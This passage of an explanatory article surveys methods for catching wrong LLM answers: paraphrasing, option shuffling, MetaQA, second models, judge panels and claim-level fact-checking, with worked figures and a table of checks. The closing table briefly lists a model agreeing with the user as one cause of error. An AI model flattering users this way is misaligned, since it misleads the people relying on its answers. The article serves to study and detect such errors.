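| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 to 55% | 57 to 87% |

The ranges cover three sets of questions and two paraphrasing models. A program that flagged an answer whenever any version of the question got a different one would flag most of Llama's right answers as well as most of its wrong ones. Ordinary paraphrases should cause fewer failures, since the paraphrasing models were trained to cause them. Another model judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, and it may have missed some changes. Even so, the results support counting how many versions get a different answer rather than reacting to a single change.

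In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested whether reordering parts of a prompt changes a model's answers. They used 16 older open models and gave the most detailed results for the largest model in each of six families. Shuffling the answer options in a medical test changed these models' accuracy by only about half a percentage point, but it changed the chosen answer on 31 to 61% of the questions. When they shuffled the worked examples in the prompt for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, only 17 to 23% of the answers changed, and most errors persisted.

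One of their medical questions concerns a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease. Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version both first chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. When the options were reordered, Llama3-8B changed its answer but the instruction-tuned version did not, so shuffling exposes only Llama3-8B's error. A better test for the instruction-tuned version would be to remove the pregnancy from the case. If the model still chose tetracycline, the pregnancy probably had little influence on its answer.

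### Rewording the answer and comparing the results

A program can also reword the answer. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaQA, a method that has the model restate its answer in several ways and write several negations of it. The model then judges each sentence separately. If it first answered that baseball is the most popular sport in Japan, it should accept the restatements and reject "Baseball is not the most popular sport in Japan".

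The program counts 1 for each rejected restatement or accepted negation and 0.5 for each "not sure", then divides the total by the number of sentences to get the error score. If one of five restatements is rejected and two of five negations are accepted, the score is 3/10, or 0.3. The program flags scores of 0.5 or more, so this answer would pass.

On three sets of questions, MetaQA caught an average of 50% of GPT-4o's wrong answers, and 70% of the answers it flagged were wrong. SelfCheckGPT, which asks the original question repeatedly, caught 31%, and 63% of the answers it flagged were wrong. At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 answers were wrong, MetaQA would flag about 101 wrong answers and 43 right ones, while SelfCheckGPT would flag about 61 wrong answers and 37 right ones. The comparison may overstate MetaQA's advantage, because Yang and colleagues report a temperature of 0.1 for all their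 experiments, and repeated answers hardly vary at that setting. MetaQA also relies on the same model to check the answers, so it will miss an error that the model repeats in every wording.

Answers may also change because the question has more than one meaning. If a user asks who won the election without saying which one, two different answers may both be right, and the remedy is to clarify the question. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) uses small changes to the prompt to find ambiguous questions, with an AUROC of up to 0.79 on a set of questions about images.

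Programs that compare answers must also consider how each question is worded, because "Is the shop open?" and "Is the shop closed?" require opposite answers to express the same fact. *SAC3* (2023), an early method that combined reworded questions with answers from a second model, therefore compares question-and-answer pairs. With ten versions of a question, such a check must generate ten extra answers and compare them, which is about as much work as semantic entropy.

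### Asking a different model

A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' mistakes differ, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

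| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The chance figures are calculated as if all wrong options were equally tempting, but a well-designed exam question often has one wrong option that attracts anyone who half knows the subject. If the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will also agree on correct answers that the key marks wrong. Similar training therefore can't explain all of the gap between 60% and 33%.

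Tan and colleagues found far less overlap, which is why they added a probe on a second model. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. This does not contradict the 60%, because the two percentages have different denominators. The chance that a second model, B, repeats an error by model A is

P(B gives the same wrong answer, given A is wrong) = P(B is wrong, given A is wrong) × P(same answer, given both are wrong)

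Kim, Garg and colleagues measured only the last factor, how often two models agree when both are wrong. If B were wrong on half of A's errors and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it would repeat 30% of A's errors. The 9.6% figure is closer to this whole product, because it is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly.

The task formats also differ. Two models that miss a four-option question have only three wrong answers to choose from, whereas a free-text question may have hundreds. Tan and colleagues counted only errors that Llama made consistently. Their figure covers a single pair of models and does not measure false alarms, where the second model is wrong and the first is right. A user who asks a second chatbot an open question can expect it to disagree with many of the first one's errors, but not necessarily 90%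 of them.

*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) saves computation by consulting a second model only when the first model's repeated answers agree moderately. This makes sense for ordinary errors, but it skips errors that the first model repeats consistently, for which a second model would be most useful.

### Why a majority can be wrong

Polling many models doesn't help if they share a mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, and the paper concludes that the models collectively know the answers. But if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is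 weak evidence for that conclusion.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts of 568 events. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, but this raises the correlation among human forecasters too.

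### When a model judges the answer

A second model can also act as a judge that reads an answer and rates it. To estimate how much a panel of judges adds, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use the effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The main panel used five open models with two prompts each, so n = 10. With ρ = 0.206, the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

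Stronger judges made fewer errors, but their errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two replies 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors were correlated (ρ = 0.56), so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of the items, they would both be wrong on 0.64% by chance, and 7.7 times that is about 5%. When one is wrong, the other would also be wrong roughly 60% of the time.

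Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel more independent, but did not make it the most accurate. The eleven models were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would be right 99.99% of the time. The reference answers came from majorities of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. Even so, agreement among all nine models is clearly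 much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges.

A model used to judge another model's answers will accept any mistake it shares. Kim, Garg and colleagues show this effect by using one model's answers as the key for grading others. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, the judge gets 80 right, and both are wrong on 15, with the same wrong answer on 9 of those. The judge accepts the 9 shared errors and rejects the model's right answers to the 5 questions that only the judge missed, so the model's score is 70 + 9 − 5 = 74. In their data, judges usually overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The judges also often favored models from their own company.

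Giving the judge the correct answer removes this problem but not all bias. For example, a grader on CORE-100 followed a misleading scenario description. Researchers still need to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones.

### Checking claims against sources

Outside evidence can expose an error that every model shares. Programs that fact-check long replies usually split the text into separate claims, retrieve evidence for each and check whether the evidence supports it.

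Models are good at the first step, extracting claims from a reply. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 replies. Only one claim misrepresented the reply, and 13 others were impossible to understand on their own, for instance because they contained "he" without a name. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, had faults in 11 of 120 text segments, most of them minor.

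Rare faults in splitting a reply into claims can still hide an error. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the program doing the splitting may turn a false statement into a true one, so that the reply passes. The number of claims also affects the score. If a reply contains one false claim and three true ones, 75% of its claims are correct. If the program divides the same true material into nine claims, the score rises to 90%, though the reply is no more accurate.

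For the second step, *ElementCheck* (2026) describes SAFE, a program that runs web searches for every claim and then judges whether the results support it. A reply with 20 claims needs at least 20 searches and 20 judgments, in addition to the splitting. FaStFact, a cheaper alternative, works with larger chunks of text and skips the search for claims that a model can assess with confidence. This saves money on well-known facts, but a false claim may go unchecked if the model is confident that it is true.

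Ganesh and colleagues found that adding retrieved documents made the models they tested more accurate overall, but that different paraphrases of a question often retrieved different documents. With retrieval, some errors that had been the same under every paraphrase changed from one paraphrase to another.

In the third step, a model typically assigns a label to each claim. The labels in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) are supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. The method uses them only to choose a threshold. After that, it filters the claims in new replies by a cheaper relevance score:

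R(c) = max over d of [sim(x, d) × sim(c, d)]

The function sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, x is the question, c is the claim and d is a retrieved document. If a document has a similarity of 0.9 to both the question and the claim, the score is 0.81. But a document that contradicts a claim may still give it a high score, because contradictory statements can have almost the same wording. For example, "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "The drug is not safe in pregnancy" differ by only one word.

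At the error rates Obeso and colleagues measured, their web-search labeling program would probably find the one mistake in a reply with 20 details, but it would also flag about three correct details as wrong.

Finding an error is easier than correcting it. Kim, Gal and colleagues studied errors that no rewording had fixed. Three methods that use outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the ones they detected, while methods without it corrected almost none. Supplying a document helps only if it contains the missing fact and the model uses it.

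### True claims that add up to a wrong answer

A source can repeat the chatbot's mistake. If a chatbot gives a single rule for the whole United Kingdom, as some did in Full Fact's audit, a web page written for readers in England could appear to confirm it. Searching for more pages doesn't help if they all make the same assumption, so the user needs the official rule for the nation they are asking about.

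A citation can also be real and on the right subject without supporting the claim. For example, a chatbot might say that a drug prevents heart attacks and cite a trial that measured only blood pressure. A program that checks whether the link works won't catch this error, so someone has to compare the claim with the cited passage.

Omitted conditions are the hardest to catch this way. Suppose a chatbot supports its advice to walk to the car wash with true claims about walking time and fuel. Sources confirm these claims, but a program such as VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, may leave out the advice itself and give the reply a perfect score. Similarly, a medical source may confirm that tetracycline works against Lyme disease, but that does not make it suitable for a pregnant patient.

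A checker could turn the advice into a claim about its result, such as "If the user walks to the car wash, the car can be washed there," which is false unless the car is already there. But the checker has to think of the right claim to test, and a model that missed this condition when answering may miss it again.

### Which check suits which cause

The best check depends on the likely cause of the error. The following pairings are based on how each mechanism works, not on a direct comparison of the checks.

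| Likely cause | Most suitable check | Check most likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A frequent fact displaces a rarer one | Look up the specific fact, or remove the word the model may have ignored | Another model that has learned the same association |
| An irrelevant word or number influences the answer | Remove or replace it | A paraphrase that keeps it |
| The order of the material influences the answer | Reorder it | Repeated sampling with the same order |
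| A prominent detail overrides an unstated condition | Keep the detail and change the goal | Claim-by-claim verification |
| The model agrees with the user | Ask neutrally in a new conversation | A judge that sees the user's opinion |
| The model guesses a fact it has not learned | Look for a source, and allow "I don't know" | A judge that lacks the same fact |
| The model has learned a common misconception | Consult a primary source | Paraphrases, other models and popular web pages |

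Users seldom know in advance what might cause a wrong answer, but the type of question can help them choose a check. A source is the better check when the question involves an obscure name. For a practical question with a conspicuous number, it is more useful to ask again with a different goal.
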